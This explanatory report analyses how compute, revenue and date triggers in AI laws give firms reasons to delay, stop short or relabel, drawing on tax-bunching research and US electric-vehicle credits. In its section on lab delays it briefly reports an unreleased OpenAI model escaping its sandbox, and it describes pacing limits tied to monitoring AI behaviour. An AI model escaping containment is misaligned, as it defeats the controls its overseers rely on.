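# Designing AI rules that start at cumulative milestones without rewarding delay, stockpiling or relabelling

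## Triggers based on dates, stocks and flows

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) contain a trigger, a condition that brings an obligation into force or ends a benefit once it is met. As a result, they rarely bind every developer from the day they pass. The condition can be a calendar date, a running total or an amount per year. Companies can usually predict when it will be met, and some have reason to delay, hurry, stockpile or relabel their products to avoid the obligation or keep the benefit. Governments have faced the same problem with production quotas, laws that expire automatically and subsidies that end after a set number of sales. AI legislation is newer, and its existing triggers date from 2024 or later.

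California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses training computation to determine which AI models it covers, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, endorsed the bill, it called that figure "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. The developer, not an official, controls when a model reaches the threshold, because it chooses the model's size, the amount of data, the number of chips and the day training begins. If a firm uses 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the training run passes 10²⁶ operations after about 29 days. With half the chips, it takes 58 days. If the firm permanently stops the original run on day 28, the model stays below the threshold and doesn't trigger the law's duties.

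### Training compute and FLOP

A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. People confuse this total with speed even in policy work. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, spells out FLOPs as operations "per second".

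Most training compute has usually gone into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large and varied data. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model for particular tasks, has taken far less. The computation used to answer users' questions after release is not training compute, though for a popular model it can add up to many times the training total.

The same article explains why legislators like the measure. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, no model can be trained without it, and its cost keeps universities and small companies far below the threshold. Developers can also estimate the figure before training, and others can verify it afterwards. The advance estimate lets a regulator learn about a large model early, but it also lets a developer plan a run that ends just short of the threshold. There is also no agreed standard for measuring compute.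 Published estimates mostly cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the count under the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

### The three conditions

Let a(s) be the nonnegative amount of some activity in period s, such as operations performed, cars sold or dollars earned. Let t be the present period.

A date trigger depends on the calendar alone. With T as the date in the law, the condition is

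t ≥ T.

A stock trigger depends on everything a firm has done so far. With K as the threshold, the condition is

a(1) + a(2) + … + a(t) ≥ K.

A flow trigger depends on activity within a window of w periods, usually a year. With k as the threshold, the condition is

a(t − w + 1) + … + a(t) ≥ k.

A company that earns $40 million a month would cross a $500 million stock trigger in its thirteenth month and stay over it, even if it never sold anything again. Under a flow trigger with the same threshold and a twelve-month window, its total would be $480 million, and it could continue at that pace for decades without crossing. At $42 million a month its total would be $504 million, but one poor month could put it back under the threshold. A date trigger would take effect on the set date regardless of the company's revenue.

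The company's control over timing therefore depends on the type of trigger. It cannot move a date, though it can change what it has done by then. It can delay a stock trigger by slowing down, but it will still cross the threshold eventually if it keeps going. It can avoid a flow trigger indefinitely by keeping to a steady pace below the threshold. Mathematically, a stock trigger is a flow trigger whose window reaches back to the beginning, so the length of the window matters a good deal. A boom that ended two years ago still counts in a three-year window but not in a one-year window.

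A compute threshold for AI models is a stock trigger with one peculiarity: the sum starts again from zero with each new model.

### Other choices in a trigger

The formulas don't specify what a(s) measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible measures, the computation that goes into a model and the number of people who end up using it. The report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and heavier bill, describes thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. It says lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as the figure when technology changes. SB 53 gives officials less room to adjust. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill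 covers. A state agency still recommends changes to the legislature in a yearly report.

A rule must also specify whose activity counts toward the total. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP per model, a company could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, using nine times the threshold without any model crossing it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for basing the trigger on the company instead, for instance on its yearly spending on AI research or compute. That would replace a stock trigger with a flow trigger. A legislature can also add up activity across a corporate group, so that a company gains nothing by moving sales into a sister company. It can even add up activity across a whole industry, so that no single firm controls when the total is reached.

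Crossing the threshold may impose a burden, as in all the AI laws discussed here, or remove a benefit, as when a tax credit ends once a manufacturer has sold a set number of cars. Lawmakers must also decide how to treat what existed before the rule. A temporary or permanent exemption for it is called grandfathering. The EU AI Act includes a temporary exemption for providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, who have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

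The conditions that end a duty get less attention than those that trigger it. A firm can fall below a revenue threshold by earning less, but it cannot undo having trained a model. A duty triggered by training therefore continues unless the legislature provides for it to end, either by raising the threshold or by letting the duty lapse when the firm withdraws the model.

### AI triggers as of December 2026

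The table lists the main AI instruments that have a compute threshold and separates the parts of each trigger by type. The only instrument without a flow test comes first. The statutes use "frontier" to describe the most computation-heavy models and their developers.

| Instrument | Status and dates | Stock part (per model) | Flow part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None in the compute test |
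| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue a year, for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, later amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue a year, for the heavier duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue a year, for most duties |
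| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Introduced July 2026; main duties would start a year after enactment at the earliest | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months: more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending; top tier, more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Anthropic draft bill (federal) | Not introduced; last edited 29 September 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations | $500 million revenue |

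Every row has a stock test, and all but the first also have a flow test. The enacted laws add a start date, and a company has no obligations under them before that date, even if it passed both tests years earlier.

The European threshold is ten times lower than the one in the three American state laws. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. A model that crosses the European threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly. Because designation depends on a regulator's judgment, a developer cannot rule it out by keeping its compute below the threshold.

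Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as the third state law built on one template, with definitions and thresholds that closely track SB 53 and the amended New York act. Illinois differs in its dates and its compulsory outside audit. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so a large developer there faces two successive date triggers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) places the audit requirement among the later duties.

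The most elaborate trigger in Congress is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and its referral to two committees on 23 July, and no later step. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the compute threshold as 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications of the model. Any developer above it would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the government of serious incidents. The two upper tiers add flow tests, which are applied on the first day of each month and cover the developer and its affiliates together over the previous 36 months. "Large" developers would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register. "Very large" ones would have to hire a licensed verification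 organisation for continuing assessment.

The starting date for a large developer is itself a small formula. If E is the day of enactment and Q the day the developer first qualifies, the framework is due by

max(E + 1 year, Q + 90 days).

A firm that qualifies six months after enactment therefore has another six months, while one that qualifies at eleven months has until about month fourteen. For the top tier, the first term is instead one year from the day the government first licenses a verification organisation with capacity to take on the work. If licensing stalls, the duty does not start, however much time passes and whatever the developer does.

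The spending test addresses a complaint about an earlier federal text, the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft added a revenue threshold for frontier developers. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, the writer recalls objecting that a lab with plenty of capital but no revenue could then train frontier models without any obligations, and considers the flaw fixed. The FRONTIER Act fixes it only partly. Such a lab would have to file the basic reports, but the tests for the upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a lab with $20 billion of spending and no sales would stay in the bottom tier, without a mandatory framework or audit.

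The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would apply above 10²⁵ FLOP to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue *or* more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A lab without sales could therefore be covered through its research spending alone. A draft bill that leaked in October turns the framework into legislative language. The draft does not name Anthropic, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirming the connection. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the draft's thresholds are 10²⁵ operations for compute and $500 million for revenue.

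Both federal texts treat a company as a frontier developer once it has trained a frontier model or started to train one. Status can therefore begin on the first day of a training run, presumably based on the planned total, instead of on the day cumulative compute passes the threshold, though the developer still chooses when to start. Both texts also count fine-tuning after the original run, so a model first trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations could cross a 10²⁶ threshold later through updates. Once a company has trained a frontier model, nothing in the FRONTIER Act's definition ends its status as a frontier developer, but its "large" or "very large" status can lapse at any monthly check. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation, which would release some firms, but only Congress could lower them.

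If either text passed, the table would have fewer entries. Both would override the frontier provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. A developer would then have one set of American thresholds to track instead of three.

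## Why an approaching threshold changes when firms act

A company that tracks a threshold also has to decide what to do as it gets close. It can work out from its plans roughly when it will cross and what will change that day, such as a new duty to pay for, a product to withdraw or a tax credit to lose. It might then stop short of the threshold, cross it later, do more beforehand, shift some activity to where the rule doesn't count it, or cross on schedule and comply. Changing the plan always involves some loss, usually of sales or product quality, so the company has reason to do it only if the saving is larger.

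### Notches and kinks

Suppose a law imposes duties costing $40 million a year on any developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit before paying for those duties. With revenue of exactly $500 million, it makes a profit of $100 million. With revenue of $600 million, it makes $120 million before the duties and $80 million after them. Its profit returns to $100 million only when revenue reaches $700 million. If the company could pick its revenue freely and cared only about this year's profit, it would never pick a figure between $500 million and $700 million.

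Economists call this kind of threshold a notch, because the total cost jumps at the line. If the line is at k, the jump is C and the firm keeps a share m of each extra dollar, the range that no firm would choose runs from k to

k + C/m.

A cheaper duty makes the range narrower. At $4 million a year it would end at $520 million.

At a kink, only the cost of each further unit changes. If the law instead charged a levy of 2 cents on every dollar above $500 million, a company with $600 million of revenue would pay $2 million and still keep 18 cents of each extra dollar. Its profit would keep rising with revenue, so it would have no revenue range to avoid. It would give up only the few sales that earn less than 2 cents on the dollar.

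AI thresholds are mostly notches, meaning that the duties arrive all at once when a developer crosses the line. Under SB 53, a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations brings the same duties as one trained with ten times as many. If another 20% of compute would add $30 million to a model's lifetime profit, but crossing the line would cost $40 million over the same period, the developer would do better to stop at 10²⁶.

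The forbidden range is less strict for a growing company, since customers won this year often stay for the next. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* works through the equivalent case for workers whose earnings today raise their wages later. The range narrows but does not disappear, because just above the line the immediate loss is large and the future gain is tiny, so moving below the line is still the better choice.

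### How economists measure bunching

Much of the evidence on notches comes from tax records. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied income tax in Pakistan, where each bracket had a higher rate that applied to a person's whole income, so the tax bill jumped at every bracket boundary. At an income of 500,000 rupees, earning one more rupee raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees and a wage earner's by 5,000. If the rate rose from 10% to 12.5%, for example, anyone earning between 500,000 and about 514,000 rupees would have taken home more by earning exactly 500,000.

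To measure the response, the two economists sorted incomes into narrow bins and counted the people in each. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near a boundary, then extended the curve across those bins to estimate how many people each would have held without the notch. The surplus just below the boundary is the bunching. The people in the surplus must have come from above the boundary, so there should be an equal shortfall there. They widened the excluded range in small steps until the surplus and shortfall matched.

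Kleven and Waseem found sharp bunching below every notch, but many people did not respond. About 90% of wage earners in the range that nobody should choose stayed there, as did 50 to 80% of the self-employed. If nothing had held these people back, bunching would have been about ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed. People with less experience of filing were more likely to stay in the range, and Kleven and Waseem attribute much of the rest to inattention and misunderstanding. Neither is likely at an AI company with a legal department and only a few thresholds to watch, though such a company may have other reasons not to respond, such as a training run that would be expensive to redesign.

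A 2008 reform in Pakistan allowed a direct comparison of notches and kinks. It let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and one with kinks, so kinks in effect replaced the notches for anyone trying to pay less tax. Bunching at the old boundaries disappeared. Any bunching at the new kinks was small and not statistically significant.

Companies can still bunch at a kink if the figure is easy to adjust. Another chapter by Waseem looks at Pakistani companies that owed either 35% of profit or 0.5% of sales, whichever was more. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of sales. Below that point a company pays tax on sales, so exaggerating its costs no longer saves it anything. Reported profits clustered around 1.43%. The cluster vanished in 2008, when the government suspended the tax on sales, and appeared at 2.86% in 2010, when the rate on sales was 1%. Real changes in production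 could explain the main cluster only if a 1% change in the return to producing changed output by about 133%. That is implausible, so the companies must mostly have changed the costs they reported.

Wage earners had less room to do this because their employers reported their pay to the tax authority. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two-thirds of wage earners' response was a real change in earnings. If developers calculate the figure that an AI threshold is based on, the threshold may therefore change how they calculate it more than how they train.

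*Bunching* (Kleven 2016) reviews how the method spread from tax to other fields, including regulation. The method would be hard to use on frontier AI. The smooth curve needs thousands of observations, and only a few companies train models near 10²⁶ operations, so two or three models just under the line could easily be a coincidence. Round numbers cause another problem. About 60% of self-employed filers in Pakistan reported incomes in even thousands, and the tax boundaries were also at round numbers, so the researchers had to subtract the clustering they saw at similar round numbers where there was no boundary. The AI thresholds are round numbers too, and engineers may choose them as targets for reasons unrelated to the rules.

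### What a month of delay is worth

Most developers near an AI threshold are growing too fast to realistically stay below it for good, so they can only choose when to cross. Suppose crossing triggers a duty that costs $40 million a year for as long as the company exists. A company that crosses a month later pays for one month less and saves about $3.3 million. If the duty instead costs $40 million once, crossing a month later only postpones the payment by a month. At a discount rate of 10%, meaning that the company values $1.10 in a year's time the same as $1 today, that delay is worth about $0.33 million.

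The company has to set this against the profit from whatever it postpones. Let c be the yearly cost of the duty, F any one-off cost, r the yearly discount rate and π the monthly profit from the postponed product. A month's delay pays if

c/12 + rF/12 > π.

Here π is additional profit. A new model that mostly takes customers from the company's older one adds less than its sales suggest.

If none of these figures ever changed, a company that gained from delaying one month would gain from delaying again every month, and would never launch. It would delay for a limited time only if something changed with the calendar. Suppose demand is growing, so that the product would earn $1 million in January, $1.5 million in February and another $0.5 million each month after that, regardless of when the company launched it. The company would wait until June, when the product would earn $3.5 million, under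 the permanent duty, but would launch in January under the one-off cost.

These sums are small for a leading AI company. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. At that pace, Anthropic takes in $3.3 million in less than half an hour. Its adjusted operating margin was 15%. If extra sales earn the same margin, delaying a new model costs more than it saves once the model would add more than $22 million of revenue a month, about 0.4% of the total. The margin on extra sales could be lower, since the unadjusted accounts show an operating loss, but even at a tenth of the adjusted margin the model would need to add less than 4%.

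$40 million a year is also probably a high figure for duties that consist mainly of documents and reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, the law requires developers to publish each model's intended uses and restrictions, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations can cost $1 million each. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* gives an official estimate for a different Californian rule, on privacy risk assessments: 120 hours of work per firm in the first year at $56.40 an hour, or about $6,800. A frontier safety framework needs far more expert work, but even a thousand times that amount would be less than $0.6 million a month, so duties this light should rarely delay a leading model.

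The decision is closer for a company near the $500 million revenue threshold. It takes in about $42 million a month, and a new product might add $2 million of profit. That would outweigh the one-off cost but not a permanent duty costing $40 million a year.

If crossing a threshold triggered a ban on products that make a company $500 million of profit a month, each month of delay would be worth $500 million, and few new products would earn enough to outweigh that. A six-month pause on the same products would cost $3 billion whenever it happened, so delaying it by a month would save only about $25 million in interest. Never triggering it would save the whole $3 billion. A company facing a pause therefore has far more to gain from stopping short of the threshold than from approaching it slowly.

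Some AI companies now favour limits of this kind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the version from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which each lab would promise not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. The pause could last weeks or years, depending on the milestone. A lab close to the limit would have good reason to speed up its monitoring research, and reason to argue for an easy milestone.

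### One growth path under the three triggers

Suppose a firm plans to use 2 units of compute in year 1, 4 in year 2 and 8 in year 3, at an even pace within each year. A rule could start when the firm's running total exceeds 10 units (a stock trigger), when its use in a calendar year exceeds 5 units (a flow trigger), or at the start of year 3 (a date trigger).

On the original plan, the running total is 6 at the end of year 2, so the firm crosses the stock line halfway through year 3. It crosses the flow line in August of that year. The firm's choices don't affect when the date arrives. The table shows how three changes to the plan would affect these crossings, with the same 14 units of work in every case.

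| Compute in years 1, 2 and 3 | Crosses the stock line of 10 | Passes the flow line of 5 a year | Units used after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 (original plan) | Halfway through year 3 | Year 3 | 8 |
| 2, 4, 5, with 3 units put off to year 4 | October of year 3 | Not before year 4 | 8 |
| 4, 5, 5, with 3 units brought forward | March of year 3 | Not in these three years | 5 |
| 2, 6, 6, with 2 units brought forward | End of April in year 3 | Year 2 | 6 |

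To stay under the flow line in year 3, the firm has to move at least 3 units out of that year. If it postpones them and keeps growing, it will cross the line in year 4, gaining one year. Bringing them forward works better, but only if the firm foresees in year 1 that it will reach the line and has the chips for the extra work. The stock line is harder to avoid. The firm would have to postpone 4 units just to end year 3 without crossing it, and the next unit would take it over.

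A firm can therefore make its position worse by preparing for the wrong trigger. Moving 2 units of work from year 3 to year 2 gets more done before the date, but it also makes the stock crossing happen two months earlier and the flow crossing a year earlier. A developer subject to all three conditions at once, as in the American state laws, has to work out which one will bind.

The lag between measurement and duty also affects when firms act. California's revenue test uses the previous calendar year, according to Bloomberg Government, so a company that passes $500 million in August doesn't face the heavier duties until January. Any December sales it can delay until January will count toward the next year's revenue instead.

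### Which way each trigger pushes

Whether a firm delays or hurries also depends on how the rule treats the firm's past activity and on whether other firms' activity counts towards the same total. The next table shows the direction of the effect for each combination, with date rows for comparison.

| Effect of the trigger and scope of the line | Earlier activity stays exempt or keeps the benefit | Earlier activity is treated like the rest |
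|---|---|---|
| Burden begins, line for one firm | Launch exempt products early, hold back whatever counts towards the total | Delay, or stop just short |
| Burden begins, line shared by an industry | Race to start before the total is reached | Little change, since restraint mostly helps rivals |
| Burden begins on a date | Rush to start before the date | Little to gain from rushing |
| Benefit ends, line for one firm | Little hurry, but some reason to time the last unit | Delay, or stop just short |
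| Benefit ends, line shared by an industry | Race for the remaining places | Weaker race, for whatever the government pays out first |
| Benefit ends on a date | Rush to qualify before the date | Weaker rush, for the same reason |

Firms race for a limited benefit only when they share the limit. Suppose a government will subsidise the next ten data centres at $1 million each. Two firms could each build five at a normal pace and collect $5 million. Hurrying adds $0.4 million to the cost of each site. If only one firm hurries, it takes all ten subsidies and makes $6 million, while the other gets nothing. If both hurry, they split the subsidies and make $3 million each. Each firm is better off hurrying whatever its rival does ($6 million against $5 million, or $3 million against nothing), so both hurry, and each makes $2 million less than if both had built at a normal pace.

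If each firm instead has its own limit of five, waiting yields $5 million and hurrying yields $3 million whatever the other firm does, so the race stops. The American tax credit for electric cars worked this way, counting sales by manufacturer, whereas fishing fleets under a common catch limit raced each other. Under a shared limit, more firms make the race worse. With ten firms sharing the ten places, each would get only one by waiting, so a firm able to take all ten would gain from hurrying even if the haste used up almost 90% of each subsidy.

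A shared threshold that burdens every firm has nearly the opposite effect. A firm that holds back to keep the industry total down bears all the losses from its restraint, while its rivals get most of the extra time before the burden begins.

### When the incentive is too weak to matter

These calculations assume that a firm can anticipate the threshold, can influence the figure that the rule counts and has enough at stake to act, but any of these assumptions can fail. For example, a developer has much less control over revenue than over training compute, since a popular product can push revenue past $500 million in a good quarter. Some taxpayers in Pakistan also influenced how they were classified. The tax code treated people as self-employed, at higher rates, once at least half their income came from self-employment, and Kleven and Waseem found people clustering just below that share.

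*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) argues that a threshold which software can check reduces accidental breaches but also makes it easier for firms to search for the edge of the rule. On this account, clearer measurement will make firms' measured figures cluster near the threshold whether or not this deliberate search outweighs the benefit of better information, but their actual conduct will cluster there only if it does. The paper adds that moving the threshold after clustering appears may just lead firms to search around the new one. These are hypotheses, though they fit the Pakistani companies, which clustered at a new profit rate once the sales tax rate changed.

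Competition, reputation and uncertainty may outweigh any gain from timing, and competition usually does when the duty is light. A developer that holds back a model for two months to save $6.6 million may lose customers to a rival and not win them back. If every rival faces the same threshold, a firm loses less by waiting when the others wait too, but the firms would have to trust each other. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary safety pause with rival labs in September 2026, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be difficult.

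The risk to a company's reputation is likewise a weaker deterrent when avoiding a threshold saves more money. A company that stopped training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to avoid publishing a safety framework would look bad if anyone found out. Even a small risk of that embarrassment would outweigh a saving of $2 million, but not one of $500 million a month.

The objection is weakest on uncertainty, which can make waiting more attractive. At a 10% discount rate, delaying the earlier example's one-off cost of $40 million by a year saves $3.6 million in present value. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the legislature will repeal the duty within that year, the expected saving triples to $10.9 million. Developers in California, New York and Illinois are in a similar position while Congress considers bills that would override their states' rules. But a firm that is unsure how a regulator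 will count its compute may have to stop well below the threshold to be safe. Stopping short is then less attractive because the firm gives up more of the model.

Leading labs sometimes accept delays far more burdensome than any reporting duty. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) gives the main reasons as the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier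 model to improve later ones.

Neither company gave a legal threshold as its reason, so these cases are not evidence of strategic delay. They do show that labs consider more than monthly profit when deciding when to train a model. Delays for other reasons also make strategic delay harder to detect, because a regulator who sees only a late start date cannot tell whether the lab was fixing its security or waiting for a rule to change.

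## Subsidies that end after a set number of sales

Strategic delay is hard to prove even in an industry that publishes its sales figures. The closest precedent for a threshold that each company reaches alone is the American tax credit for electric cars, which Congress created in 2008. A buyer could take up to $7,500 off their federal income tax bill. Each manufacturer had an allowance of 200,000 qualifying cars, a stock trigger that counted all its American sales from 2010 onwards. Tesla and General Motors (GM) both reached it in the second half of 2018.

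### What one day was worth

Under the rule in the IRS notice *Phase-out of Credit for New Qualified Plug-in Electric Drive Motor Vehicles* (2018), the full credit lasted until the end of the calendar quarter after the one in which a manufacturer sold its 200,000th car. The credit then fell to $3,750 for two quarters, to $1,875 for two more, and then to zero. Any number of cars could qualify before it ended.

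Because the schedule ran in whole quarters, a maker that sold its 200,000th car on 1 July instead of 30 June delayed every later step by three months.

| Quarter | Credit after crossing on 30 June | Credit after crossing on 1 July | Gain per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September | $7,500 | $7,500 | $0 |
| October to December | $3,750 | $7,500 | $3,750 |
| January to March | $3,750 | $3,750 | $0 |
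| April to June | $1,875 | $3,750 | $1,875 |
| July to September | $1,875 | $1,875 | $0 |
| October to December | $0 | $1,875 | $1,875 |

At 50,000 sales a quarter, the gains come to $187.5 million in the first autumn and $93.75 million in each of two later quarters. The total is $375 million, the same as one extra quarter at the full credit. Holding back 5,000 cars worth $60,000 each for two weeks would cost about $1.2 million in interest at 10% a year. But the credit went to the buyers, so the maker gained only if it could charge more or sell more.

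Lohawala (2023), in *Roadblock or Accelerator?*, points out this gain from crossing the sales threshold a quarter later. The paper adds that companies also have a reason to wait because the first to cross has to compete with rivals whose customers still receive the full credit.

### Tesla in the summer of 2018

Tesla (2018) reported in its second-quarter letter to shareholders that it made its 200,000th American delivery in July, and the IRS (2018) later confirmed that the company reached that total in the third quarter. Tesla's customers kept the full tax credit until the end of December. If the company had reached 200,000 in June, the credit would have been halved on 1 October.

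InsideEVs, a trade news site, puts Tesla's deliveries at 32,600 in December 2018 and 53,975 in the second quarter of 2019. Buyers of those cars alone could claim about $223 million more in tax credits than if Tesla had reached the sales threshold in June 2018.

Tesla had an unusual number of undelivered cars at the end of June. On 2 July, Tesla (2018) reported that it had built 53,339 cars in the quarter and delivered 40,740. Another 15,058 were on their way to customers, including 11,166 of the new Model 3. A year earlier, Tesla (2017) had reported about 3,500 in transit. The company said the increase came from a late surge in production, and it did build 5,031 Model 3s in the last seven days of June. At that rate, the Model 3s in transit were a little over two weeks of output. In its shareholder letter, Tesla attributed the $579 million rise in its stock of finished cars to the "timing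 of deliveries".

By the end of September, Tesla had passed the threshold and had no reason to hold cars back, yet Tesla (2018) still reported 11,824 in transit and described delivery logistics as one of its main challenges. This rough comparison suggests that most of the June backlog can be explained without the tax credit. The credit might explain the roughly 3,200 additional cars in transit at the end of June, and a few thousand cars could have determined the quarter in which Tesla passed the threshold. In July, InsideEVs was withholding its own sales estimates because they suggested that Tesla might already have passed it in June. InsideEVs could not confirm this because Tesla had until 31 July to report its count to the IRS and there was some doubt about whether a sale meant delivery or the transfer of legal title.

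Cars sold in Canada did not count towards the American total. Tesla sold 456 Model 3s there in May, the model's first month in the country, according to registration data in Green Car Reports, which estimated about 1,850 for June. The site suggested that Tesla was motivated both by a wish to postpone reaching the American threshold and by an election in Ontario, where the leading candidate had promised to cut a rebate worth up to 14,000 Canadian dollars. A writer at Electrek, another trade site, expected Tesla to favour Canada and push American deliveries into July, and noted that some people with Model 3 reservations had been told to wait longer.

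Fortune's *Tesla Buyers Hear Clock Ticking as $7,500 Credit Phases Out* (2018) reports that Gene Munster, an analyst at Loup Ventures, speculated on 2 July that Tesla's Canadian deliveries and cars in transit might reflect an effort to "game the tax credit". Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said there was "definitely no intentional slowdown in anything", though he also said Tesla had not paid extra to speed up deliveries at the end of the quarter. A company that usually hurries in the last weeks of a quarter can delay reaching a sales threshold by not hurrying. But Tesla also had another reason not to hurry, as it was trying to spread deliveries of its older models more evenly.

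Lohawala reports that Model 3 sales jumped 130% in July. Sales of GM's Chevrolet Volt suggest that the season alone cannot explain the jump, and the late surge in production could account for at least part of it. Lohawala also compared quarterly sales of electric models across manufacturers. In the simplest version of the comparison, Tesla and GM sold about 3,000 fewer cars a quarter while the cap constrained them. Once Lohawala allowed each company its own growth trend, the estimate changed sign and was no longer statistically significant. The timing of the crossing and the build-up of cars are documented, but the motive is an inference.

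The buyers' response was much clearer. Once Tesla crossed the sales threshold, customers knew when the credit would be cut, and they rushed to buy before the first cut. InsideEVs estimates that Tesla's American deliveries fell from 32,600 in December 2018 to 8,000 in January 2019, when the credit halved.

### General Motors in the autumn

GM sold 3,949 Bolt electric cars in the United States in the third quarter of 2018, down from 6,710 a year earlier, according to Electrek. A spokesman said GM was diverting production to Canada and South Korea and had low stocks in the United States. This looks similar to Tesla's Canadian deliveries to an observer looking for strategic delay.

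Other evidence fits that reading less well. In July, when American sales of the Bolt were already weakening, GM said that demand in all three countries exceeded production. It also announced a 20% increase in Bolt output from the fourth quarter, according to The Truth About Cars' *As the Chevrolet Bolt's U.S. Sales Cool Off* (2018). The Drive reports that American sales of the Volt rose 23% while the Bolt's fell. Both cars counted towards the 200,000 cap, so a company trying to stay under it had reason to hold back both.

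GM also said months ahead that it would cross the 200,000-sale threshold in the fourth quarter, and InsideEVs' *Chevy Volt and Bolt Estimates* put the crossing in November or very early December. Electrek reports that GM delivered 6,212 Bolts and 5,063 Volts that quarter. At that pace, delaying the crossing until January would have been worth about $85 million in credits. But GM would have had to hold back several weeks of sales, and it raised production instead. The IRS's *Plug-in electric vehicle manufacturer crosses 200,000 sold threshold* (2019) confirms that the credit on GM's cars halved on 1 April 2019.

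### The hybrid credit and the Toyota Prius

Congress had used the same design before. A 2005 law gave buyers of hybrid cars a credit of up to $3,400. After a manufacturer had sold 60,000 hybrids, the credit for its cars shrank on the same quarterly schedule. Critics alleged that the cap was meant to stop Toyota and Honda from gaining more than American carmakers.

Toyota had little chance to delay reaching the threshold of 60,000 sales. It sold more than 42,000 hybrids in the first quarter of 2006 and reached the threshold in the second. To put that off until July, it would have had to sell fewer than 18,000 in the second quarter, less than half as many as in the first.

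The buyers could choose their dates more easily. *Tax Credits and the Market for Hybrid Vehicles* (Sallee, 2007) is an early draft of a study of the Prius, Toyota's best-selling hybrid. It uses records of the price, exact date, financing terms and dealer's cost for individual sales from January 2003 to April 2007. The subsidy changed three times in that period. A credit of $3,150 replaced a much less valuable tax deduction on 1 January 2006, and it was halved on 1 October 2006 and again on 1 April 2007. Sallee compares daily Prius sales around each date with sales of Toyota's ordinary saloons and with the pattern a year earlier.

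Buyers waited for the subsidy to rise and bought early when it was about to be cut. On average, they shifted about 15% of a month's sales, and the largest subsidy change shifted the most. All of this happened within two weeks of each change. Limited supply partly explains why more people did not change when they bought. Only 28% of the Priuses sold in the first two weeks of October 2006 had been at a dealer in September.

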